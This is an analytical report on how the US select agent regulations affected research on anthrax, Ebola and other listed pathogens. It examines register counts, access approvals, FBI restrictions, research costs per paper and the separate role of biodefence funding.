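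The programme says that the shares of universities, companies and government laboratories have stayed consistent since 2015, so each group has shrunk by roughly a fifth. There is no sign, for instance, that federal laboratories have replaced universities. But an organisation's type is a weak indicator of its size. The share of universities could be the same even if every small university group had left and every large one had stayed.

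Organisations that hold Tier 1 agents bear the heaviest fixed costs, so if those costs had been driving organisations out since 2015, the Tier 1 share of the register should have shrunk. Instead it has averaged around 50%, and it was 52% in 2024, when 119 entities held at least one Tier 1 agent. This is reasonable evidence that Tier 1 costs were not the main cause of the decline since 2015. It doesn't show whether they caused the earlier drop, because by the end of 2015 holders had already had more than two years to comply or leave.

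The closest proxy for size in the annual reports is the number of people approved to handle agents. The table shows these approvals by type of entity at the end of 2024. A person with access at several organisations is counted once at each.

| Type of entity | Entities | Share of entities | Access approvals | Share of approvals | Approvals per entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 82 | 36% | 3,517 | 38% | 43 |
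| State and local government | 66 | 29% | 972 | 11% | 15 |
| Commercial | 39 | 17% | 1,221 | 13% | 31 |
| Federal government | 31 | 13% | 2,763 | 30% | 89 |
| Private non-profit | 12 | 5% | 752 | 8% | 63 |

An average federal entity has about six times as many approved people as a state or local one. Federal entities make up 13% of the register but have 30% of the approvals, so approved people are spread less evenly across entities than the count of 230 alone would suggest.

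These figures also give a minimum value for the index. If each entity's share of approvals represents its share of the field, and all entities of the same type are the same size, the index is 0.0058. Any differences in size within a type would raise it. The real value could be several times higher, because a large research university and a small college both count as academic. The number of people with access is also an imperfect measure of research, because some of them run tests or look after animals and never publish a paper.

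The government could calculate the share of the largest four organisations, because its database records each entity's location, its agents and the names of everyone with access. The public reports give only totals, so outsiders cannot work out that share or tell whether it has risen.

The totals show that the remaining organisations are not cutting staff overall. The number of people with approved access rose 3.5%, from 8,599 at the end of 2023 to 8,902 a year later, while the number of entities rose 1.8%. Approved transfers of agents halved between 2015 and 2024, which is a less healthy sign. One year of staff growth is also too little to show that the surviving organisations have absorbed the work of those that left.

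### Agents outside the register

These counts omit some organisations that have select agents. Many of these organisations have them lawfully and briefly, under the exemption for clinical and diagnostic laboratories. Unregistered laboratories reported finding an agent in a sample roughly 360 times in 2024, but few of those laboratories would count as part of the research field.

CDC wrote in its January 2024 proposal that since 2003 there had been at least 100 reports from organisations that discovered an agent or toxin they were not registered to possess. Many of the samples were from studies by people who had since left, and nobody had taken charge of them. Others were labelled with obsolete names for the organism, and some had sat in laboratories that stopped using them decades before the rules existed.

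One hundred reports in about two decades, or five a year, is probably an undercount. Possession without registration can bring civil or criminal penalties, so an organisation that reports an old vial admits a violation. Someone who quietly destroys the vial leaves no record. Registered organisations have similar problems on a smaller scale. Two of the 14 security matters that the programme referred to the FBI in 2024 concerned agents that were found outside registered rooms or were missing from the inventory.

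CDC proposed to explicitly require such reports by law and to create a dedicated form for them. It addressed the form again in a notice dated 8 September 2026. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary, says organisations had until then reported discoveries on a form designed mainly for thefts, losses and releases. Comments on the notice closed on 9 November 2026.

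In most cases nobody was working with the material, so the discoveries hardly change the account of active research. But they weaken the assumption that a register of dangerous holdings is complete once its rules have been in force for 20 years. Most of the organisations did not know the material was in their freezers, and none had set out to evade registration.

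## What happened to anthrax and Ebola research after the 2002 law?

American research on anthrax and Ebola grew after the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 and spread to more institutions, but it produced far fewer papers per dollar. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) provides most of the evidence. It uses data from published papers, which cover earlier years than the register does.

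### How the researchers measured the field

The study compared papers on *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, and on Ebola virus from before and after 2002. Excluding papers that the rules could not have affected, such as review articles, it counted how many papers appeared each year, how many people wrote them, and how many of those people were new to the organism.

They also separated research that used live, virulent organisms from research that did not. The rules apply to possession, so a chemist who studies a single anthrax protein or a biologist who works with a harmless vaccine strain may never need a certificate. Any direct effect of the rules should be strongest in research that used live, virulent organisms.

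The comparison organism was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. Trends across microbiology, such as rising salaries or longer author lists, should appear in *Klebsiella* research too. But it is an imperfect control, because laboratories normally handle it at biosafety level 2 and it attracted no comparable increase in biodefence funding. A difference between *Klebsiella* and the two select agents could therefore come from the funding as easily as from the rules.

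Figures for research spending came from two databases. CRISP listed NIH grants, and the RAND Corporation's RaDIUS covered federal research more widely. The researchers also telephoned scientists in the field to ask whether the results matched their experience.

### More papers and more newcomers

The number of papers per year rose markedly once the rules were in force, according to Morse. Dias and colleagues also found that there were more authors and that new ones entered the field faster, and concluded that the field had been stimulated overall after 2002.

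CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that Elizabeth Casman, who led the research, said there had been no mass exodus of American scientists, which critics of the laws had expected. A few well-known scientists announced that they were giving up work on select agents, but newcomers more than replaced them.

This finding is stronger because, according to Morse, the newcomers entered live-pathogen research, which the rules govern most strictly, and the influx was still visible after the researchers controlled for funding. They saw no such influx among *Klebsiella* researchers. Morse also suggests that scientists who had worked under the old rules may have resented the change more than later arrivals who knew only the new ones.

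However, a new author can enter the field without setting up a new laboratory. A doctoral student who joins an established anthrax group counts as a newcomer, as does a statistician who analyses the group's data without touching the bacteria, and neither has to register a laboratory. The author counts show that people could still enter the field, but perhaps mostly by joining organisations already in it.

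### No gatekeepers

The result most relevant to concentration is that research did not gather around a few "gatekeeper institutions", although the researchers had expected it to.

To test this, they drew a network for each organism, linking two organisations whenever their scientists wrote a paper together. A gatekeeper is an organisation that others must go through to reach the rest of the network. Suppose five universities publish on Ebola, and four of them write joint papers only with the fifth. Those four can form six pairs, and each pair is connected only through the fifth university. If the five instead form a ring, in which each writes papers with its two neighbours, each university is on the shortest path between just one pair of others. Network analysts call the number of pairs an organisation connects in this way its "betweenness", and a field with gatekeepers has a few organisations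 with very high scores.

Both networks gained organisations, and those organisations collaborated more. There was good reason to expect the first pattern instead, because the rules made it harder to hold live organisms. A university without a suitable laboratory would have to find a partner that had one, and a handful of well-equipped centres could have ended up choosing who worked on what.

The Army's laboratories did not control access to anthrax and Ebola research after the 2002 law, although they were obvious candidates to do so. They had worked on these pathogens for decades and had rare high-containment space, but the networks show enough links outside the Army to rule out that control. The Army's laboratories became much more collaborative after 2002, according to CMU Portugal, and according to Morse this change occurred in live-pathogen work on both organisms. A newcomer without a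 containment laboratory could enter the field through a willing Army partner, but would then depend on that partner.

Government programmes were creating such links at the time. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described 11 regional centres of excellence that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had supported since 2003. The centres involved nearly 500 principal investigators at almost 300 institutions, roughly as many institutions as the entire select agent register contained in 2015. Most of the investigators were new to biodefence, and many of the institutions probably contributed without holding a select agent.

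A growing research network is compatible with the later decline in registrations, partly because only one of the organisations behind a joint paper needs a certificate to hold the pathogen. A registered laboratory can infect the animals, kill the virus in the tissue samples and send the samples to an immunologist whose university has never registered. The two sets of evidence also cover different years, since the Carnegie Mellon paper appeared in 2010 and the consistent series of registrations begins in 2015.

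A network without gatekeepers can still be concentrated as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. One university could write half of all anthrax papers with its own staff and still have a low betweenness score. Morse calls the field "less centralized", meaning that it involved more institutions. The shares of output held by the largest few institutions before and after 2002 would answer the question more directly, but nobody has published them. Still, the number of publishing organisations rose, when it should have fallen if the rules had forced most small groups out.

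### Fewer foreign partners in one part of anthrax research

American and foreign scientists collaborated more on Ebola research. They collaborated less on anthrax, but only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Some foreign institutions lost all their American partners, while others worked with theirs more closely than before.

In a press article on this result, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant reported that American laboratories working on anthrax or Ebola were collaborating less with foreign ones, probably because of the laws. The paper Grant was covering found the opposite for Ebola.

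The anthrax result is also odd if the select agent rules caused it. The rules restrict shipments of live organisms, so the losses should have appeared in research on live pathogens, but they appeared in research that didn't use them. Perhaps live anthrax work had few foreign partners to lose. Perhaps universities had become wary of anything connected with anthrax, or American groups with new funding no longer needed help from abroad.

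The interviews suggest that the rules delayed joint work more than they prevented it. Scientists told the researchers that the rules had not affected their partnerships, and most thought collaboration and the range of expertise in the field had grown. But they found joint work much slower and more tedious because of limits on laboratory access and on moving organisms, especially to and from other countries. Morse objects that the researchers did not establish how much of the trouble came from export licences, which are separate from the select agent programme.

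The Army virologist Lisa Hensley gave Grant an example in her interview. A soldier had died of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever in Afghanistan, and doctors had sent him to a German institute for study. Nine months later, Hensley's laboratory was still trying to obtain the virus. She pointed out that other countries had adopted strict laws modelled on the American ones, and that their scientists had become hesitant to share samples. American policy may therefore have indirectly caused the delay, in which case changing the American rules would not quickly fix it.

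### Why did authors leave sooner?

Higher turnover was one of the two harmful effects that Dias and colleagues reported. After 2002, researchers who published on select agents entered and left their field faster, while those who published on *Klebsiella* did not.

Morse suggests an innocent explanation, that many of the newcomers may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. Students have a large effect on figures like these. A hypothetical laboratory might have one permanent head and three doctoral students at a time, each of whom publishes for three years and is then replaced. After nine years, a database of papers would show that nine of the ten authors had left, even though the laboratory never shrank or changed hands.

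*Klebsiella* laboratories have students too, so ordinary student turnover cannot explain why the two fields diverged. Morse's explanation requires that students became a larger share of select agent authors after 2002, which is plausible because the field suddenly had money for many new places.

The other explanation is more worrying. Established scientists may have moved into select agent research when grants became available, then returned to their previous subjects because they couldn't tolerate the paperwork or the delays. Counting new entrants would then make the field look open, even though incumbents, who already had certificates and trained staff, outlasted one group of newcomers after another. Short grants could produce the same pattern on their own if newcomers left when the money ran out.

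The order of names on papers could help separate these cases. The last author on a biomedical paper usually heads the laboratory, so a rise in last authors who appear for a few years and then disappear would suggest that new groups were failing. If only first and middle authors disappeared, most of them were probably students and junior staff. The overall turnover rate fits either explanation, so on its own it is weak evidence that the rules drove newcomers away.

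### What happened to the cost of a paper

The researchers considered the loss of efficiency the most striking effect. They measured efficiency as the number of papers on each organism per million dollars of research money awarded. The table converts the averages Morse gives into an approximate cost per paper.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase | Increase relative to *Klebsiella* |
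|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times | – |

The last column adjusts for the general rise in research costs. If the cost of an anthrax paper had risen only as fast as that of a *Klebsiella* paper, it would have been about $90,000 after 2002. It was actually $333,000, which leaves about $243,000 per paper unexplained. For Ebola, about $57,000 per paper is unexplained.

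Published accounts disagree about the control, *Klebsiella*. Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, a podcast script for Scientific American, reported that the *Klebsiella* figures "stayed the same". Discover's *Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive* quoted Scientific American on this, so it adds no independent support. Morse's specific figures, 26 and 17, are better evidence than a general remark in a short podcast. Both accounts might have some basis if the *Klebsiella* figure varied so much from year to year that the researchers did not consider the fall significant.

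The full increases of 5.7 times for anthrax and 2.3 times for Ebola hold if the control really did not change, but they shrink to 3.7 and 1.5 if Morse is right. The researchers' main finding, a two- to fivefold increase in cost, matches the uncorrected figures, as does Casman's remark to Grant that anthrax research had become perhaps five times as expensive and Ebola research perhaps twice. The fivefold figure therefore probably includes a general rise in costs that the laws did not cause.

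Small numbers also make the estimates less precise than they look. An average reported as three papers per million dollars could have been anything from 2.5 to 3.5 before rounding. If all six averages were rounded to whole numbers, the corrected increase is between about 2.9 and 4.8 times for anthrax and between about 1.3 and 1.8 times for Ebola.

### Morse's objections

Morse accepts that the cost per paper rose but denies that the regulations alone explain the rise. He had helped design the original rules as a CDC official, so he was hardly neutral, but his objections are reasonable. He also notes that the researchers themselves recognised that their data were weak.

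Changes in how scientists' salaries were funded cannot explain much of the 3.7-fold increase that remains for anthrax after dividing by the *Klebsiella* control. Universities had begun to make scientists charge more of their own salaries to grants. This leaves less grant money for experiments, so papers per dollar fall even if nobody works less efficiently. But *Klebsiella* researchers at the same universities faced the same trend, so dividing by the control should remove most of this effect.

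Morse also points to the rising cost of buying small laboratory animals and primates, and of conducting animal studies at biosafety levels 3 and 4. Using *Klebsiella* research as a control can correct for the price of mice, but not for the cost of experiments on monkeys in sealed laboratories, which few *Klebsiella* researchers would ever need. Some of that cost comes from containment that a prudent laboratory would want even without a register.

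His most damaging point is that the researchers did not consider what kind of research the money funded. After the anthrax letters, the government wanted vaccines and drugs. Testing a vaccine to regulators' standards can be expensive and take years, and it may produce one paper or none. Papers per dollar would fall as this work expanded, even if every project ran as efficiently as before.

A rough calculation of the shift assumes that a development project costs ten times as much per paper as basic research, which is an invented ratio, and that basic research became more expensive only at the *Klebsiella* rate. To bring the averages down to the observed levels, development would have to go from nothing before 2002 to about 80% of anthrax spending and about 40% of Ebola spending afterwards. This suggests that a change in the type of work could plausibly explain the whole Ebola increase, but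 would have to be extreme to explain the whole anthrax increase.

Timing may exaggerate the increase too. Papers appear years after the grants that pay for them. If funding grows at a rate g each year and the average paper appears L years after its grant, a comparison of papers and awards from the same year gives:

measured papers per dollar = true papers per dollar ÷ (1 + g)^L

If funding grows by 50% a year and papers appear two years after the awards, measured output per dollar falls by a factor of 2.25 even if scientists remain equally productive. This too would nearly account for the uncorrected Ebola figure. The distortion disappears once funding levels off, and a researcher can avoid it by matching papers with awards from two or three years earlier. Comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot correct for it, because *Klebsiella* funding did not surge in the same way.

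Another weakness is that a funding database captures only money recorded under the right heading. Before 2001, a scientist might have used a general bacteriology grant to fund an anthrax paper. Once the government offered money specifically for biodefence, the same scientist had good reason to put "anthrax" in the application. This change in labelling would make the earlier research look cheaper than it was.

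### How much of the increase was compliance?

Direct compliance spending probably accounts for only part of the unexplained $243,000 per anthrax paper. CDC estimates that compliance costs an organisation $153,000 a year. If the organisation publishes three papers a year, that is $51,000 per paper, or about a fifth of the unexplained amount; if it publishes only one, it is the full $153,000. The universities' higher estimates would account for more.

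These sums leave out scientists' time, which the interviewees complained about most. Nearly all of them objected to the paperwork. Some told Casman that their work took twice as long because of it, and that research money was going to cameras, guards and walls. If work typically took twice as long and most of a project's cost were wages, the delay alone would almost double the cost of a paper. That would more than explain the corrected Ebola increase and would explain much of the anthrax one.

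Grant gives examples of the paperwork that took up scientists' time. They had to record the exact volume of a sample and report it to the authorities, even when they had only moved drops of bacteria or virus between containers in the same laboratory. "Making the paperwork less absurd would really help," Casman said. Martin Hugh-Jones, an anthrax specialist at Louisiana State University whom Casman had interviewed, said that it was "getting grossly impossible to do meaningful research".

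When Hensley joined her Army laboratory in 1998, she waited about a month for clearance to enter the level 4 area. By 2010, she said, a newcomer needed six to nine months of background checks and medical and psychological tests just to enter a level 3 laboratory and begin training for level 4. During that time the newcomer cannot do the work they were hired for. Hensley acknowledged that the Army imposes rules beyond the federal ones, so her experience probably overstates the delay at a university.

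Casman's interviewees had also chosen to stay in the field, and they estimated lost time from memory. Their accounts make it likely that the rules raised costs noticeably, particularly for anthrax, but can't establish by how much. "Fivefold" is too high an estimate of the increase caused by regulation.

The cost of anthrax research may have risen so much more than the cost of Ebola research because anthrax work was less restricted before the law. Ebola research already required the highest level of containment, which only a few institutions could provide, so the rules added less to their costs. An anthrax laboratory at an ordinary university had more to buy. Anthrax was also the organism in the letters, and may have received more of the money for vaccines and drugs.

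### How entry can stay open while costs rise

Anthrax and Ebola research attracted newcomers while costs multiplied because funding grew even faster. Anthrax papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3, but the total number of papers rose, so anthrax funding must have grown to more than 5.7 times its earlier level. By the same reasoning, Ebola funding must have more than doubled.

The same arithmetic applies to laboratories. An invented field with $10 million a year can support ten laboratories that each cost $1 million a year to run. If the rules and the new type of work raise that cost to $3 million while funding rises to $60 million, the field can support 20. Anyone counting laboratories or authors would see the field double and conclude that the rules did no harm. Without the extra funding, however, the higher cost would have cut the number of laboratories to three.

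A rise in the number of newcomers therefore shows that the reward for entering the field outweighed the barrier, but not how high the barrier was. It is also little evidence about scientists who wanted to work on an unfashionable agent with no new funding. Anthrax and Ebola were among the best-known listed organisms. A small group studying an obscure livestock disease might have faced the same fixed costs with no increase in its budget, and the Carnegie Mellon data would not include that group.

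### Research since 2010

Nobody appears to have extended the papers-per-dollar series past the original study or repeated the analysis for other select agents. The study's "after" period covers at most about seven years and ends before the Tier 1 rules of 2012. For much of that time, laboratories were still buying locks and learning the procedures, so the cost per paper may have fallen since. It may instead have risen, because Tier 1 added requirements for both anthrax and Ebola.

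Later publication counts cover narrower subjects. *Bibliometric Analysis and Visualization Mapping of Anthrax Vaccine Publications*, which covers 1991 to 2021, found that papers increased significantly after 2000, with a clear American lead. It attributes the growth partly to the 2001 anthrax letters. This agrees with the earlier finding that output rose, but a count of vaccine papers cannot show what the papers cost or whether a few institutions came to dominate. A longer series of Ebola publication counts would be hard to interpret because the 2014 West African epidemic brought in so much new money and so many new researchers.

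For *Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies*, Berger (2018) spoke with people affected by the rules, including public health and environmental health officials from state, local, territorial and tribal bodies. She distinguished the time, money and other resources spent directly on compliance from what organisations gave up as a result, such as research, training opportunities and the ability to do select agent work at all.

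Such losses are largely invisible in the Carnegie Mellon figures. A project that a laboratory drops before applying for a grant adds neither papers nor dollars, so the ratio between them stays the same. The cost per paper measures how expensive research became for those who went ahead.

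## Which researchers left, and which were kept out?

Between 2012 and 2024, the number of people approved to handle select agents fell by about a third. Formal refusals explain almost none of the fall, because the government turns away only about 20 people a year. More scientists may have left or stayed away by choice, but nobody has counted them.

Most newcomers have to join an already registered organisation because new registrations are very rare. The first annual report from the Federal Select Agent Program (2016) lists 27 withdrawals in 2015, more than in any year since. That leaves 78 withdrawals and one revocation in the next nine years. The register shrank by 61 over that period, so only 18 organisations joined. The earlier estimate of about 33 was too high because it was based on 2015 being an average year. The corrected nine-year entry rate is 6%, and the exit rate is 27%.

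Many of the organisations that left in 2015 were not doing research. Of the 27 that left, 15 were state and local government laboratories, and seven of those did only diagnostic work. Two organisations had changed the direction of their research. One company held too little toxin to need registration and wanted to reduce its administrative burden. Ten organisations gave no reason for leaving.

### How many people have access

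The table combines Morse's figure for 2012 with figures from the programme's annual reports. The 2018 count of organisations is calculated from the changes published for 2019.

| End of year | People with access | Registered organisations | People per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 13,171 | over 400 | under 33 |
| 2016 | 9,663 | 276 | 35 |
| 2017 | 9,916 | 263 | 38 |
| 2018 | 8,434 | 253 | 33 |
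| 2019 | 8,360 | 247 | 34 |
| 2021 | 8,367 | 233 | 36 |
| 2023 | 8,599 | 226 | 38 |
| 2024 | 8,902 | 230 | 39 |

These figures are a poor measure of how many scientists work in the field, because they include technicians and support staff. A laboratory that stops its animal experiments might take ten animal carers off its list without losing a scientist. The figures are an even worse measure of new scientists. The Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, but that number includes renewals, which are required every three years, as well as first approvals, and it counts some people more than once because they are approved at more than one organisation.

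The number of people with access fell by 27% between 2012 and 2016, while the number of registered organisations fell by nearly a third, so many people probably lost access when their organisation gave up its registration. Tier 1 suitability assessments also began in this period, which gave laboratories a reason to remove people who rarely needed to enter.

The drop of almost 1,500 people in 2018 may partly reflect a change in what was counted. In the Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2017, the approvals at each type of organisation add up to 9,916, exactly the stated number of people. They should add up to more, because someone with access at two organisations is counted twice. If 9,916 is really a count of approvals, the comparable figure in the program's report for 2019 is 8,650 approvals, not 8,360 people. That difference would account for just under a fifth of the fall between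 2017 and 2019.

The rest of the fall has no published explanation. Approvals fell at every type of organisation, by 5% at companies and by 19% at non-profit bodies and at state and local laboratories, although the register lost only 16 organisations. The programme may have removed the records of people who had already left, so it would be unwise to conclude that more than a thousand scientists gave up in a single year.

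Since 2019 the number of approved people has risen by 6% while the number of registered organisations has fallen by 7%. The change is greatest in the federal government, where registered organisations fell from about 39 to 31, with seven withdrawing in 2021, while access approvals rose from 2,615 to 2,763. The average federal organisation therefore went from 67 approved people to 89. These federal figures are the clearest sign in the register that work has become concentrated in fewer places, though some agencies may simply have merged their registrations.

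Far more people leave the list through ordinary staff turnover than are refused a place on it. An approval lasts three years at most, so everyone with access at the end of 2017 had been approved in 2015 or later. The programme granted 12,179 approvals from 2015 to 2017, and 9,916 were still active at the end of that period. The other 2,263 had ended early, except for some that their holders had renewed early. The programme refused 43 people over the same three years.

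### Who fails the FBI check

From the start of the programme to the end of 2015, the FBI carried out 58,734 checks and identified 345 restricted persons, or one for every 170 checks. First-time applicants must have failed at a higher rate, because the total includes repeat checks on people who had already passed.

Annual reports for six of the nine years since then add another 118 people, and each of the other three years added between 10 and 30. That brings the total since 2003 to roughly 500 to 550.

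The programme has published the reasons for several years. A person can have more than one, so the 2015 reasons add up to more than 16.

| Reason | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction for a crime carrying more than a year in prison | 14 | 11 | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| In the country unlawfully | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Unlawful drug use | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| National of a state that sponsors terrorism | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
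| Other | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| People restricted | 16 | 17 | 27 | 22 | 18 |

Convictions account for 60 of these 100 people. The crimes need not have been serious, because the test is the maximum sentence the law allows, not the sentence the court imposed. Eight of the 14 convictions in 2015 were for misdemeanours.

The nationality rule caught only three people in the five years. It probably keeps out more, because a laboratory head who knows the rule will not put forward an Iranian student who lacks permanent residence. Still, the rule covers few countries, and it has never covered China or India, which send the most graduate students to the United States.

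Unlawful presence became the most common reason for a restriction in 2024. Some people in this category may be scientists whose visas were in transition. Two people overturned such a finding in 2019 by showing that they were in the country lawfully, and the Federal Select Agent Program recorded a third case in 2021. Four people appealed restrictions of various kinds in 2024, and all lost.

More applicants drop out of the process than fail it. In 2016, 40 applicants never finished applying and 10 were restricted, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The next year, 25 did not finish and 17 were restricted. Some of the dropouts may have changed jobs, and others may have expected to fail. These are the only figures that come close to measuring deterrence, and they leave out everyone who never applied.

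### Public departures and the Butler case

In 2004 Jennifer Gaudioso and Reynolds Salerno, of Sandia National Laboratories, pointed to scientists who had publicly abandoned select agent research rather than meet the new requirements. Morse, citing them, says only that there was "more than one". These cases show that the rules drove out some experienced people, but they are a poor guide to how many left, because a junior scientist who quietly chooses another organism doesn't make the news.

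The prosecution of Thomas Butler gave scientists a more personal reason for caution. Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, reported in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. When the FBI questioned him, he signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed them, but he later withdrew it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. That December a jury acquitted him of most of the charges involving plague, including lying to the FBI, but convicted him on 47 counts. Three concerned a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania, and most of the others involved payments for clinical research. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

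The Butler case provides little evidence about the registration rules, which took effect in February 2003, after Butler had reported the vials missing. But scientists could see that a colleague had gone to prison after reporting vials missing. Nobody appears to have measured how many of them avoided select agents as a result.

### Fear of an accidental violation

The investigators in Sutton's survey considered the FBI check the most effective part of the rules. Most backed regulation, though many feared violating it by accident. A scientist can support a rule that keeps criminals away from anthrax and still worry that an inspector will find a vial missing.

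The fear has some basis, because the programme reports every loss to the FBI, including nine in 2024. Eight of those were record-keeping problems, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth. All 12 losses reported in 2015 turned out to be either record-keeping errors or samples that staff had sterilised as waste by mistake. Between 2004 and 2010, Morse writes, laboratories reported 88 losses, and investigators confirmed only one, a shipment of the fungus that causes valley fever, which the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a commercial shipping facility.

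Punishment is much rarer than an FBI referral. In 2024 the programme referred one organisation for possible civil penalties over its inventory and records. In 2019 it referred 18 matters of all kinds to the FBI. By the end of that year, the FBI had found no criminal connection in nine and was still considering the other nine.

Even so, the risk probably discourages newcomers more than incumbents. Someone who has studied plague for 20 years would have to abandon much of their expertise to avoid it, while a new doctoral student can easily choose a bacterium that is not on the list.

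### Destroyed collections

The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested in 2010 that many curators had destroyed their collections rather than register. Casadevall and Michael Imperiale wrote a separate article on the subject that year. There is no reliable count of the strains that disappeared.

Morse replies that the programme worked hard to place unwanted collections elsewhere. He adds that an unknown number had been lost before the rules for lack of lasting funding, and that the cost of maintaining collections under the rules, rather than the rules themselves, may have led to the destruction. The point about earlier losses is fair. The distinction between the rules and their cost is weak, since a curator who can't afford the required locks and records gives up the collection because of the rules.

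A strain from a past outbreak may be impossible to replace. Casadevall and Relman point out that people with some training can isolate many select agents from nature, but a fresh anthrax sample from a Texas pasture will not show which strains were circulating there in 1950. Researchers need old strains to trace how a pathogen has changed and to check whether a test or vaccine works against its full range of strains.

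Each loss therefore makes the remaining collections more valuable. Suppose ten laboratories hold samples from the same old outbreak and eight destroy theirs. A newcomer who wants to study the outbreak must ask one of the other two, which can refuse or demand a share of the credit. Even the programme's rescues favour incumbents, because only a registered organisation can take in a collection, so fewer organisations hold the surviving strains.

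Researchers can partly get around this by importing strains. The programme approved 26 imports in 2019 and 53 in 2024, although many of those in 2024 were for work on animal and plant diseases. The co-authorship networks for anthrax and Ebola showed no gatekeepers after 2002, so lost collections do not seem to have given a few institutions control of those two fields. Nobody has checked whether the same is true for less popular organisms, which had fewer collections to begin with.

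### The National Research Council on recruitment

The National Research Council's 2009 report, *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, came out while the government was considering stricter screening of laboratory staff, a year after the Justice Department blamed an Army scientist for the anthrax letters. The committee judged the existing FBI check appropriate. It put more faith in a culture of trust and responsibility inside laboratories, where colleagues would notice and report worrying behaviour, and it wanted stricter rules for agents that would be more useful as weapons.

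The committee had good reason to worry that heavier vetting would deter capable scientists, since they can easily work on something else. But nobody had counted the people who stayed away, and the Carnegie Mellon study the following year found that new authors had entered anthrax and Ebola research faster after 2002. The report therefore can't support the claim that the rules had already caused a general shortage of recruits, though it gives stronger support to the narrower claim that each further layer of screening risks losing some good people.

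The committee also recommended that appeals consider the circumstances behind a disqualification as well as whether the facts were correct. This would help someone with an old conviction and a blameless career since. The four successful appeals recorded in 2019 and 2021 all disputed the facts. Three people showed that they were in the country lawfully, and the fourth showed that a criminal charge had been dismissed.

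## Did the rules cause these changes, or did biodefence funding?

The strict registration rules and most of the new biodefence money arrived in the same year, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. The biodefence budget of NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) rose from $187 million in fiscal 2002 to $1,162 million in fiscal 2003 (October 2002 to September 2003). The rules took effect in February 2003.

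Biodefence funding probably explains most of the growth in papers and newcomers up to 2010. The later fall in registrations fits the 2012 changes to the rules and the list better than shrinking budgets, but the evidence for this is mainly timing.

### Biodefence spending by year

The table gives three measures of spending in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The NIAID budgets come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), and the totals for all federal biodefence research come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*. The widest measure comes from Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013). It covers all civilian biodefence, including hospital preparedness, but excludes Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs.

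| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence | All federal biodefence research | All civilian biodefence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | – | – |
| 2001 | 42 | 583 | – |
| 2002 | 187 | 1,179 | – |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,616 | – |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 3,063 | – |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 3,107 | – |
| 2006 | 1,664 (estimate) | 3,170 | 5,840 |
| 2007 | – | 3,024 (estimate) | 5,486 |
| 2008 | – | 3,338 (request) | 5,455 |
| 2009 | – | – | 6,001 |
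| 2010 | – | – | 5,654 |
| 2011 | – | – | 5,734 |
| 2012 | – | – | 5,560 |
| 2013 | – | – | 5,857 (estimate) |

Federal research spending rose more than fivefold between 2001 and 2004, then stayed almost level. A level budget buys less each year as prices rise. Sekar and Angert (2025), in *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*, calculate that NIH's overall purchasing power peaked in fiscal 2003, declined for more than a decade, then grew from 2016 to 2023.

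Scientists responded quickly to the new money. NIAID supported 95 biodefence research projects in 2001 and 741 in 2004. In 2004 it approved 316 applications for biodefence grants, a success rate of 25.9%, which implies about 1,220 applications. Biodefence grants were only slightly easier to win than NIAID's other grants, which had a success rate of 23.5%. The rules did not deter applicants in general, although many of these projects needed no select agent. NIAID's biodefence money covered more than 50 organisms, including drug-resistant tuberculosis and *Salmonella*.

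The projects also became more expensive. Dividing NIAID's spending by its number of grants gives an average of about $284,000 per biodefence grant in 2001 and $644,000 in 2004. The average for other grants rose only from $408,000 to $464,000. Compliance costs could have contributed to the faster rise for biodefence grants, but so could NIAID's emphasis on developing products such as vaccines and drugs.

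NIAID's account also confirms that relabelled grants could distort the cost per paper, because general microbiology funds paid for anthrax and plague research before 2003 and biodefence funds paid for it afterwards. NIAID also warned against using CRISP, one of the two databases behind the Carnegie Mellon study, because more grant abstracts contained the word "plague" than there were grants to study the plague bacterium. The warning is sound, although NIAID was defending itself at the time against a letter, based partly on CRISP data, in which more than 750 microbiologists accused it of diverting money to biodefence.

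### How grants could hide a barrier

Generous grants could hide a barrier to small laboratories until budgets tighten. Suppose a laboratory needs at least $150,000 a year for experiments and registration costs it $200,000. With $400,000 in grants, it has $200,000 left for experiments and can stay in the field. If its grants fall by a fifth, to $320,000, it has only $120,000 left and has to leave.

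The same laboratory would have survived either the registration cost or the funding cut alone, so it is a mistake to attribute its exit to only one of them. A centre with $10 million a year would survive both.

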